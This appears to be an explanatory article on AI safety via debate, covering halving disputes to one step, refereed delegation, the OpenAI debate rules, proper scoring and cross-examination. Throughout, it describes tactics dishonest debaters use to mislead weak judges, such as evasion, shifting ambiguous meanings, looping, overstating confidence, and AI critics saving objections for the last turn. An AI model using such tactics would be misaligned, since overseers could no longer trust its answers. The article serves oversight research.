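# Settling debates over derivations by narrowing them to one disputed step

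## How one disputed step can settle a whole argument

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure for getting correct answers from experts whose work the questioner cannot check. Two experts, the debaters, argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge who knows less about the subject than either of them picks the winner. In experiments, the organisers usually assign the sides. The honest debater argues for the correct answer and the dishonest debater for a wrong one, and the judge does not know which is which. The debaters may be people or AI systems, but researchers care mostly about AI systems. These can produce answers that no available person has the time or skill to verify, and their trainers still need a way to reward correct ones.

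Many answers rest on a derivation, an argument that reaches its conclusion through a series of steps. Mathematical proofs, solutions to physics problems, and runs of a computer program are all derivations. Each step is one inference, small enough to judge right or wrong by itself. In some derivations the steps form a chain, where each uses the result of the one before. In others they form a tree, where the main claim rests on several sub-claims, which rest on further sub-claims, down to statements that need no more support.

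Debaters can narrow a dispute over a derivation by moving from the whole argument to one disputed part, then to a part of that part, until a single step is left for the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI system submits a large change to a program, and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function through and defends the value. The reviewer then disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the documented one. A human judge can look up the version without having read the change.

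### Reading everything, hearing one expert, or finding the disagreement

A judge with enough time and skill could read the whole derivation, but long documents would take an expert too long. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so an expert would have to read an entire contract to label one training example.

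Consultancy takes less effort than debate, because the judge questions one expert, hears no opponent, and decides whether to believe the answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares debate with a form of consultancy in which the consultant argues for the correct answer half of the time and for a wrong one otherwise. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50 percent. The researchers meant this setup as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to give answers that sound true, whether or not they are.

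With two experts, the judge can look for the point where their accounts diverge and decide only that. Having an opponent and narrowing the dispute are separate aids, and Michael and colleagues tested only the first. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, while two debaters or a single consultant who had read the stories argued and showed them short quotations. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. But the debaters did not have to narrow their dispute to one step. The judge heard both sides argue the whole question and chose when to end the session, so the ten-point gain is evidence for having an opponent in reading comprehension and has no bearing on narrowing. That evidence is also somewhat weak, because the team developed the consultancy condition only in June 2023,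 four months after it began collecting debates, and found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

### Why a false conclusion leaves a false step

True premises and correct steps give a true conclusion. Both debaters agree that the premises are true, so if the conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong.

The debaters agree on the starting point r₀ but disagree on the conclusion rₙ, where r₁, r₂, …, rₙ are the results after each step. There must therefore be a number k such that they agree on rₖ and disagree on rₖ₊₁. At that step they apply the same rule to the same result and get different answers, so at least one of them has made a mistake. A judge can find out who by checking that step.

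Checking the disputed step exposes a debater who is wrong. This proves the other debater right only if one of the two is honest, and every guarantee based on the idea depends on that assumption.

### Halving

Repeatedly halving the derivation finds the disputed step much sooner than comparing the two accounts result by result, which might require the judge to follow most of the chain. One debater, the defender, stands by the derivation, and the other, the challenger, disputes its conclusion. The defender states the result at the midpoint. If the challenger accepts it, the debaters keep only the second half. If the challenger disputes it, they keep only the first half. Either way, the remaining half has an agreed start and a disputed end, and they repeat the process on it.

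Suppose the defender claims that the whole numbers from 1 to 8 add up to 37, when the correct total is 36. The derivation starts from 0 and makes eight additions, each producing a running total.

| Round | Steps in dispute | Midpoint | Defender's total | Challenger's reply | Steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | after step 4 | 10 | accepts | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | after step 6 | 22 | disputes: 21 | 5 and 6 |
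| 3 | 5 and 6 | after step 5 | 15 | accepts | 6 |

After three rounds, the only step the debaters still dispute is "15 + 6 = 22". Both accept the 15, so the judge only has to add 6 to it. The judge does not need to know that the right total is 36, and never looks at the last two steps, 22 + 7 = 29 and 29 + 8 = 37, which are correct as additions.

The defender cannot avoid a false step by choosing other midpoints. Had the defender given the true total of 21 after six steps, the challenger would have accepted it, and the defender would then have had to get from 21 to 37 by adding 7 and 8, so one of those two additions would have been wrong. A dishonest challenger cannot win either if the defender claims 36 and gives the true running totals, because every path through the midpoints then ends at a correct addition. However, halving tests the conclusion, and a derivation can contain bad steps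 that halving never checks. If one addition comes out too high by one and a later one too low by one, the defender still arrives at 36, the challenger agrees, and no dispute begins.

Each round cuts the disputed part in half, so a dispute over a derivation of n steps narrows to a single step after log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Eight steps take three rounds, 1,024 take 10, and a million take 20. Doubling the length of the derivation adds one round.

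### What halving requires

Halving settles a dispute if the debaters can state intermediate results exactly, the honest debater knows the right ones, and the judge can check one step. Adding small numbers meets these requirements so easily that they are hard to notice.

Unlike a running total of 15, a sentence in ordinary English may not mean the same thing in every round, so a debater can reinterpret an earlier statement once the dispute has moved on. Steps that involve a random draw are also a problem, because two honest experts can start from the same result and reach different ones, so their disagreement no longer shows that one of them made a mistake.

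The challenger in the example could answer "21" after working out the running totals. Someone who had only looked up the correct sum would know that 37 was wrong but not which half contained the error. In a long enough derivation, even an expert can be in that position, and then halving fails.

The disputed step must be small enough for the particular judge to check. Checking 15 + 6 takes a second, but checking a single inference in quantum mechanics may require a physics degree. If the judge lacks that training, the debaters must break the inference into smaller steps, or the judge will again have to trust one of them.

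### Refereed delegation

Computer programs meet these requirements unusually well, and computer scientists built working versions of halving before anyone proposed it for AI safety. The theory behind them concerns refereed games. In these games, two provers with unlimited computing power try to convince an efficient verifier of opposite answers, and the prover who is right plays honestly. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz and its central results to a 1997 paper by Feige and Kilian.

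In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) applied the idea to cloud computing. A client with a weak computer sends the same program to several servers. If their outputs differ, the client acts as referee, and it gets the correct output as long as at least one server is honest, even if it doesn't know which one. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the computation. They built a prototype named Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on live cloud servers.

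*VerSum* (Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) describes how Quin conducts the search. For a run of n steps, the client asks both servers for the state of the machine after n/2 steps. If the servers agree, it asks for the state after 3n/4 steps, and if they disagree, for the state after n/4. It continues in this way until it finds that the servers agree on the state after m steps but disagree on the state after m + 1. The honest server can then show that it carried out that one step correctly. The state includes everything in the machine's memory and can be very large, so a server sends a hash of it, a short fingerprint that in practice no other state will share. The hash also commits the server to that state, so it cannot later claim to have been in a different one.

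*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to the training of neural networks. Two companies' servers may train the same model from the same data and end with different weights. A training run can involve many thousands of updates to the weights, so the referee first finds the earliest update after which the servers' records differ. Redoing even that one update would mean moving many gigabytes to the referee, so the search continues inside the update until it reaches a single mathematical operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Recomputing that operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

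Getting servers' results to match exactly was an obstacle there. Computers round decimal numbers as they go, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Different graphics chips add in different orders, so two honest servers could disagree about a sum. Arun and colleagues had to write a library that makes every chip add in the same order, which slowed a small Llama language model by about 60 percent. A cryptographic proof that the server ran the program correctly takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as running the program itself. Refereed delegation needs far less, but its guarantee is weaker. If every server is dishonest, the referee will expose all but one and accept the last one's wrong output.

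A blockchain can also serve as the judge. The computers that maintain the Ethereum ledger agree reliably on small calculations but cannot practically run large ones. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) proposed a "verification game" in which a Solver posts a result, a Challenger disputes it, and the Ethereum network judges. In each round, the Solver posts fingerprints of the computation at c evenly spaced points, and the Challenger names the first one that looks wrong. This narrows t steps to one in log t / log c rounds. A player who fails to answer in time loses. Canetti and colleagues could assume that someone would check the result, but Teutsch and Reitwießner also wanted to give people a reason to check. Their design makes Solvers submit a wrong result about once in every thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it. In a later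 design, *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), each team commits at the outset to one hash that covers every state in the computation, so the referee can also catch false claims made during the search.

### The 2018 debate proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) extended the contest between two experts to questions in general, with a human judge. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Trainers have a model play against copies of itself and reward it for winning, hoping that the best way to win is to tell the truth. That hope depends on what Irving and his coauthors call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this holds in a given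 setting is an empirical question.

The full case for an answer is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies. It is far too large to show anyone, and in a debate of this kind the debaters follow only one path through it. Beth Barnes, who later ran human debate experiments at OpenAI, explained the reasoning in an interview on the podcast AXRP. One debater has the tree in mind, and the other travels down it looking for a flawed leaf, which is a sub-claim at the end of the path that the judge decides directly. If a capable opponent trying to find a flaw arrives at a sound leaf, that is evidence for the whole tree. Barnes added that the strength of this evidence depends on the opponent, so a transcript in which the opponent missed the relevant criticism is weak evidence.

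For arguments that seem to require following every step in order, Irving and colleagues proposed halving the argument. A debater states the conclusion of the first half, and the debate continues in whichever half is disputed. Their experiment did not test this, because it had no derivation to narrow. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels, and 88.9 percent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the six pixels. This comparison mixes the effect of debate with the effect of informed pixel selection, since debaters who can see the image will pick more informative pixels than chance does.

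The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of its operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists treat this as a rough mark of what is feasible. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it runs. Examples include playing Go perfectly with a limit on turns and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as a description of its state stays small.

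Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose such a judge so that debaters who play perfectly will lead it to the correct answer. By comparison, a judge who checks a solution offered by one expert can decide only problems in the class NP, those whose solutions have a short proof. The proof of the PSPACE result uses a standard theorem by which every problem in the class takes the form

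∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where q is the question and H is the judge. In words, there is an opening statement such that, whatever the reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which the judge says yes. This is also a description of a debate that the first speaker can win.

One example in the 2018 paper, counting the primes below some enormous x, shows how halving lets a weak judge settle a claim about a very large range. Alice states how many primes there are below x and how many are below x/2, which fixes a count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts is also false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until the range contains one number. The judge does some additions and subtractions along the way, then tests that number for primality.

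The same arithmetic covers any computation with limited memory. A machine whose complete state fits in S bits can be in at most 2^S states. If it returned to an earlier state it would loop forever, so a run that finishes takes fewer than 2^S steps. Repeated halving narrows 2^S steps to one in S rounds, and in each round the judge reads one midpoint, which is a state of S bits. If S is 100, the run may be about 10³⁰ steps long, but the judge reads only about 10,000 bits and checks one step.

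But to play this game, Alice must say what state the machine is in after half of those 10³⁰ steps, and Bob must know whether she is right. No computer could run the machine long enough to find out. The theorem avoids this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power and restricting only the judge. In effect, this assumes that the honest debater knows every intermediate result. Feige and Kilian made the same assumption in 1997. According to Kol and Raz, they showed that one round is enough for PSPACE if the verifier questions the two provers in private, and that many rounds let it handle every problem solvable in exponential time.

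Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect trainable models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also noted that halving a simulation works only if the simulation is deterministic. In its announcement of *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI also cautioned that human judges might decide badly even after the debaters have reached the simplest possible dispute, because the judges are not clever enough or believe what they want to believe.

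Later theory considers the debaters' computation separately from the judge's. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, which included the contract example, limits the honest debater to a realistic amount of computation. In its version of halving, one debater states the middle configuration, the other picks a half, and the judge checks a single transition at the end. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T operations, not much more than it takes to run the computation once. With this limit, the method covers only derivations that an honest debater could work through in full.

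Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their basic protocol, one debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, the other gives the number of one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step, with no rounds of halving. For a circuit of s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. With 1,024 gates that makes 13: ten to identify the disputed gate, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads need only grow logarithmically with the length of the question. That theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters, so the challenger can always name a faulty gate if there is one.

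## Setting the rules: claims, objections and the choice of the next dispute

In the verification game that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for Ethereum, a player who does not answer in time loses, but people who debate in ordinary language can ignore a question, or answer a slightly different one, and carry on. A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when it had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew little physics. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) set out rules that applied narrowing to arguments in plain English. The team revised the rules later that year, after finding more ways for a dishonest debater to escape.

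### Why free-text debates failed

In the earliest debates, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters and could say what they liked. The honest debater had to find the flaw in the other side's argument and keep the debate on that flaw until the judge could see it. This often failed. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too vague to answer. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections each side had dealt with, and debaters often repeated versions of their most persuasive point.

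One of these debates was about ice floating in water. The honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater did not want to answer, so they asked what "varying" density meant and added a question of their own.

In her interview with Filan (2021), the host of AXRP, Barnes described a listener who hears two physicists discuss a problem the listener does not understand at all. Each physicist says the other has made a mistake, and the listener cannot tell which accusation to look into. More attentive judges would not have solved this problem. The physicists can tell which accusation to look into, so Barnes wanted rules that use what they know.

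Dishonest debaters also did well when they set the terms of the discussion. They broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. It seemed to the team that honest debaters did worse when they only attacked such a case than when they built their own. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, worried that attacking and defending might not be equally easy, a known problem in competitive debating. The team also worried that speaking first or last might be an advantage. It therefore wanted both debaters to move at the same time, and each to build an argument and attack the other's.

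All of these early debates had an opponent, but clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still could not reliably find the right answer to these questions. The team had not measured how much narrowing might add. It had first planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after reading a single explanation, but dropped the plan because it wanted to improve the rules faster.

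### One round

Under the 2020 rules, each round is about one claim and one objection to it, with one debater defending each. If the debate ends in that round, the judge decides whether the claim with the objection attached is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. A depth limit, fixed in advance, sets how many times the debate may recurse.

The debaters begin by writing their arguments at the same time. Each argument consists of two to four sub-claims, which must fit into 250 characters (about 40 words) together with the claim or objection they support. This leaves no room to support the sub-claims themselves, so that has to wait for later rounds. To save space, debaters can number a piece of text and refer back to it.

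Next, both debaters write objections to each other's arguments, again at the same time. They can object to a specific sub-claim or to the structure of the argument, for example because the sub-claims do not establish the conclusion. They may make as many objections as fit into another 250 characters.

If the depth limit allows another round, each debater then concedes or challenges each objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument, so the judge reads the argument with the correction in it. A debater who challenges an objection risks the whole debate on it.

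If any objections have been challenged, one of them becomes the subject of the next round. The debaters start again with two to four sub-claims each, now about a much smaller question, and the depth limit falls by one. Whoever wins the new round wins the debate, so a debater cannot lose on the smaller question and then argue that it never mattered.

The debate stops when the depth limit reaches zero or when neither debater has challenged an objection. The judge receives a document containing every round but decides only the last, using the earlier rounds to understand what the words in the last one refer to. According to Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, judges had five minutes for the final round by August 2020.

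When the last round decides the whole debate, an honest debater can lose because of one careless sub-claim. Barnes and colleagues accepted this harshness because the alternative was to have judges weigh two large arguments against each other. They thought judges who do not understand the subject would be more likely to manage a very small question.

### Counting the primes up to 20

The team illustrated the rules by asking how many primes there are up to 20, which anyone can check. The dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater objects that there are eight.

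| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection | Primes in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | 8 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | 4 | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | 1 | 7 |

To reach nine, the dishonest debater must count a prime that does not exist. There are four primes between 10 and 20, so a debater who counts those correctly must claim five up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four, the dishonest debater challenges the objection, and the debate moves to the primes up to 10. The same thing happens in the second round. There are three primes up to 5, so a dishonest debater who counts those correctly must claim two between 5 and 10, and the honest debater objects that there is only one.

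The phrase "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous, and the range contains two primes only if it includes 5. The honest debater has already asked what the phrase means, and the dishonest debater has answered that it covers numbers above 5, up to and including 10, so the dishonest debater can't later defend the claim by counting 5. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the structure of the argument instead, because 5 would then be counted in both halves.

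No objections remain in the third round, so the judge decides it by testing the numbers from 6 to 10, without ever counting the primes up to 20.

Counting primes, like adding small numbers, makes narrowing look easier than it is. Barnes and colleagues were already fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics. They chose physics puzzles for their experiments to study less exact reasoning.

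### What the judge assumes

Under the rules, the organisers tell the judge that both debaters are doing their best to persuade, and that exactly one of them is trying to be as helpful as possible and to make only true claims.

This makes the judge's work much easier, because the judge mainly has to look for a lie. If the judge finds convincing evidence that a debater has lied or misled, that debater should lose, however good the rest of their case seems. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can treat it as true, because one of them is honest.

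In an experiment, the organisers can make sure that one debater is honest, but when two copies of an AI model debate in training, both may lie. Barnes and colleagues argued that honesty is still the best strategy if the judge prefers an honest debater more than half of the time, whatever dishonest strategy the opponent uses. A debater who lies then has worse than even odds against an honest opponent, so how the judge decides between two liars does not affect which strategy is best.

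But the argument only describes models that already play as well as possible. Early in training, both models may lie often, and a judge who punishes every lie equally gives them no credit for lying less. Barnes and colleagues thought this might make honest strategies hard to learn. One reader of *Writeup* replied that the judge's decisions would still train the models toward honesty. If debates often end when someone catches a lie, the debater who lies more will usually be caught first. The reader added that this depends on how much judges reward a debater for catching errors irrelevant to the question.

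### When nobody challenges an objection

When a debate stops before the depth limit because neither debater has challenged anything, the judge should assume, under the rules, that arguing about any of the conceded objections would more likely than not have led the judge to accept it. The judge should also assume that there are no other obvious objections the judge would probably have accepted.

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was the wrong way to reason. They gave the example of a dishonest debater with a 10 percent chance of winning. Because a new round decides the whole debate, this debater gains from raising any objection with more than a 10 percent chance of success.

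Suppose an objection has a 15 percent chance of succeeding. If the honest debater challenges it, they would win 85 percent of the time. If the point is minor, conceding it might leave them with an 88 percent chance of winning, so they should concede. The judge is then supposed to assume that the objection was probably valid, even though it had an 85 percent chance of failing.

Telling the judge to give conceded objections less weight would not be enough. Conceding would then hurt a debater's case less, so debaters would concede more often, and the judge would have to adjust again. The right inference from a concession depends on how debaters decide what to concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer. Barnes and colleagues kept the instruction and listed the problem as unsolved.

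### Changing what the debaters argue about

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) described further problems and a change to the rules for each. One problem was that it can be unclear whether a claim counts as true. Their example was "the King of France is bald", which philosophers have long argued over because France has no king. A debate over such a claim can turn into a debate about the word "true".

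Under the revised rules, debaters argue about which answer to a question is better. In each round, both debaters write sub-questions with their own answers, and either can offer a different answer to one of the opponent's sub-questions. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, a debater can answer that there is no such king. The judge can prefer that answer to both "yes" and "no" without deciding what either would mean.

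A dishonest debater can also mislead without making a false claim. For example, the debater might argue that a floating ice cube raises the water level in a glass when it melts, because part of the ice is above the surface and the water from that part joins the rest. Both supporting statements are true, but the level stays the same, because ice shrinks as it melts and the meltwater fills exactly the space that the underwater part of the ice did. An honest debater who has to attack one of the two statements will find nothing wrong with either.

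The 2020 rules already let debaters object to the structure of an argument. Barnes and Christiano turned this into a question in every round about which answer is better, given that round's questions and answers, so the honest debater always has something to attack. In the ice example, the honest debater can accept both statements and take the debate to this question, to explain why they do not show that the level rises.

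### Scoring uncertain answers

Experts are often unsure, and the rules should let them say so. But if the judge only picks a winner, a debater can gain by exaggerating. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 percent and the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent. In the 98 cases out of 100 where such a claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater's answer looks better. A model trained to win as often as possible will therefore learn to exaggerate.

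Barnes and Christiano proposed giving debaters points with a proper scoring rule. This is a formula under which a debater expects the highest score by stating the probability that they really believe. Their rule measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probability over the other's. If p is the probability that the honest debater gave to what happened and q is the probability that the dishonest debater gave to it, the honest debater gains

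ln(p/q)

and the dishonest debater loses the same amount.

When the claim is true, the honest debater gains ln(0.98/0.9999), or about −0.02. When the claim is false, the honest debater gains ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, because it gave that outcome a 2 percent chance and the dishonest debater gave it only 0.01 percent. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points from the 98 true ones, and the honest debater gains about 10.6 from the two false ones. The dishonest debater wins far more often but ends up well behind, so the model has to learn to raise its expected score rather than its number of wins.

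Giving each sub-claim its own probability causes another problem when the sub-claims are connected. Suppose the dishonest debater says that A and B are both true, and that together they would prove the honest answer wrong. The honest debater has good reasons to trust their own answer, so they know that A and B cannot both be true, but they don't know which is false. If they give each a 50 percent chance, a judge who treats the two as independent will conclude that there is a 25 percent chance that both are true.

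The revised rules let the honest debater state the connection between A and B. When one debater has written a series of questions, both debaters answer each question assuming that the writer's answers to the earlier ones are right. The honest debater can give A a 50 percent chance of being true, and B no chance if A is true. The chance that both are true is then zero, which is what the honest debater believes.

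### Who chooses the next dispute

In halving, a single challenger chooses which half to keep. The OpenAI debates have two challengers, because both sides make arguments and raise objections. The judge cannot choose between them. Barnes told Filan that a judge would be guessing every time, because it only becomes clear which dispute is worth pursuing after someone has pursued it.

The 2020 rules did not settle how to choose among several challenged objections. To be cautious, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose. The honest debater could not steer the debate to the flaw they had found, and had to be ready to win whichever dispute the opponent picked. If honest debaters won under those conditions, they should also win under easier ones. A loss would be harder to interpret, because it might only show that the dishonest debater had found the point most likely to confuse the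 judge. The method also works only in experiments, since the organisers must know who is dishonest.

A random draw does not require anyone to know this. Each debater proposes a dispute, and the draw picks one of the two. But a dishonest debater can keep proposing the same question and return the debate to it whenever they win the draw. Barnes and Christiano called this looping. Suppose the honest debater must win five draws in a row to reach the flaw, and every return to the old question undoes their progress. With even odds in each round, this takes 62 rounds on average. If they must win ten in a row, it takes 2,046.

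A depth limit would end such a debate, but perhaps on a question the judge cannot decide. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because debates that always end in a draw are useless.

Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up part of their score to choose the next dispute. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they are willing to give up a small amount. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, a random draw decides between them, and if neither is, the debate ends.

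A debater loses points each time they choose the next dispute. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can still come out ahead by reaching it. For example, if winning is worth 100 points and each choice loses 2, a debater who has to choose ten times loses 20 points and finishes 80 ahead. A dishonest debater can lose the same 20 points steering the debate through a sound argument, but will never reach a mistake that wins them back. They also lose points each time they return to the same question. The deduction has to be small, or an honest debater might end up with a net loss when a flaw takes many rounds to reach.

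A different abuse has appeared in debates between AI models. In some of these, a proposer model offers a solution and a critic model comments on it. The May 2026 forum post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* discusses an experiment in which models learned by debating copies of themselves. Critics gained an unfair advantage by saving their best criticism for the last turn.

The post recommends a rule from American policy debate, a competitive format for school and college teams. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in their final speeches, the rebuttals. The side that defends the proposal also speaks last.

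In a reply to the post, a former competitive debater who now works on AI debate doubted that such rules would carry over. They suit debates in which each side can present its whole case at the start, whereas narrowing is for arguments too large for that, so debaters have to introduce new sub-claims in every round. As a better remedy, the commenter suggested letting the proposer give up a few points for another round to answer a bad objection that the critic had saved for the end. Having both sides speak at the same time would stop either from taking advantage of the other's last statement, but it would help less because both could still save their best argument for the end.

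The reply also pointed out that models have no reason to concede unless conceding helps them. Under the OpenAI rules it does, because a debater who concedes a weak point avoids a new round that they would probably lose.

Paying for the choice works only if the honest debater knows which dispute leads to the mistake; otherwise the debater can only guess. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the choice back to a single challenger, who does not need to know where the mistake is. The challenger can either object that the main claim depends too heavily on small errors in its sub-claims or draw one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that the protocol sets.

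## Using cross-examination to fix what a disputed step means

Under the 2020 rules, debaters end up defending one small claim, but it may still be ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem mainly after they introduced recursion. A short claim taken out of a long argument loses the context that showed what it meant, and 250 characters leave little room to restore it. Narrowing therefore gave dishonest debaters a new way to avoid refutation, by exploiting the ambiguity.

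### One claim with two meanings

Suppose the dishonest debater wants to prove a false conclusion, Y. They make two sub-claims, that X is true and that X implies Y. On one reading, X is true but does not imply Y, and on another, X implies Y but is false. No reading makes both sub-claims true, so the argument fails whatever X means.

The honest debater still has to choose which sub-claim to dispute. If they dispute that X is true, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the reading of X that is true. If they dispute that X implies Y, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the reading that implies Y. The judge decides only the last round, where the dishonest debater is defending something correct. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

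If the term X had only two possible meanings, the honest debater could ask which one was meant. But the answer may contain other terms that need explaining, and the judge can read only a limited amount. As long as two readings remain, the dishonest debater can switch between them. The judge cannot rule against everyone who is vague, because honest debaters also have to be vague when they have so little space.

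### The iceberg's displacement

One of the team's physics debates was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

The water level does not change. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the escaping air weighs almost nothing. Suppose the tub is full to the brim, the ice weighs 90 kilograms, and a 20-litre bubble lies entirely below the waterline. The iceberg displaces 90 litres of water, 70 with ice and 20 with air. When the air escapes, water fills the hollow, and the ice sinks until 90 litres of it are below the waterline.

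| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | "Its displacement increases" | "If its displacement increases, water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 70 litres | 90 litres | True | False |
| Ice and trapped air | 90 litres | 90 litres | False | True |

The dishonest debater can talk about the ice alone when the opponent disputes the increase, and about the ice and the air together when the opponent disputes the spill.

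The honest debater can try to explain that the opponent used one meaning earlier and is now defending another. This is hard to do in a few words, and Barnes and colleagues found that it did not work reliably. They expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts, since volume and displacement are fairly easy for a judge to understand. Even with these simpler concepts, they found further ambiguities, such as whether "weight" meant mass times gravity or that force minus the slight upward push of the surrounding air on the iceberg.

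### Questioning a saved copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination, an idea that came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss. Each time a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater as they were then. The opponent can later ask this copy a question, with question and answer each limited to 200 characters. The copy knows nothing about what happened after the statement, including, as Barnes and Christiano point out, which part of the argument the debate moved on to.

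The question can be about a claim, an objection or an earlier answer in cross-examination. The opponent can ask it a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose one answer to show the judge. That question and answer then replace the opponent's argument for the round. The judge doesn't see the rest of the questioning, so it takes none of the judge's time.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice only or to the ice and the air. If the copy answers "ice only", the honest debater disputes the claim that water will spill over. If it answers "ice and air", they dispute the claim that the displacement increases. Either way, the disputed sub-claim is false, and the honest debater can quote the copy's answer if the opponent later changes the meaning.

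A dishonest debater could avoid committing to either meaning, so that its copies give different answers on different tries. But the copies do not know which meaning the debater will need later, so some of their answers will contradict what it goes on to say. If each copy has a 60 percent chance of answering "ice only" and otherwise answers "ice and air", ten tries will produce both answers more than 99 percent of the time. The honest debater can then show the judge the answer that contradicts the opponent's current position. The dishonest debater can avoid this by answering consistently, but consistent answers reveal where the flaw is.

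They could also refuse to choose, for example by saying that neither option is right. The team hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the evasive replies. A debater who will not say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on it later. Barnes and colleagues called their general argument "hand-wavy" and thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. They wrote that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but did not compare judges' accuracy with and without it.

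Repeated questioning can also hurt honest debaters. If a copy of an honest debater gives a carelessly worded answer one time in twenty, an opponent who asks ten times has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one careless answer to quote.

### When states are too large to read

The same problem appears in halving when the judge cannot read a full description of an intermediate result. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation with 2ⁿ steps, in which the machine's state at any moment is longer than the entire debate transcript. The dishonest debater claims a false final state and can describe the midpoint to the judge only roughly, so an enormous number of exact states may fit the description.

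In the first round, the honest debater can still find which half to dispute by asking one question. They compare the midpoint that really follows from the start with the midpoint that would lead to the false result. The two midpoints must differ in at least one bit, so the debater asks the opponent for the value of one that differs and disputes whichever half the answer makes false.

After another round, however, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be rough descriptions. Exponentially many versions of the middle may fit some version of the start, and exponentially many may fit some version of the end, even though none fits both. The honest debater then cannot find out which half is wrong by asking the live opponent any practical number of questions.

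With cross-examination, debaters can question copies from the start of the debate. Suppose that, for every bit of every state, these copies give one answer more than half the time. Together, these usual answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. Since the final state is false, the record must contain a wrong step, which the honest debater can find by halving.

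The last dispute is about a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater states those bits as recorded, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks the copies for that bit several times and quotes an answer that contradicts the change.

Servers in refereed delegation commit to large states by sending hashes. Debaters cannot hash what they mean by "the iceberg", but cross-examining a saved copy of a debater can hold that debater to what it originally meant.

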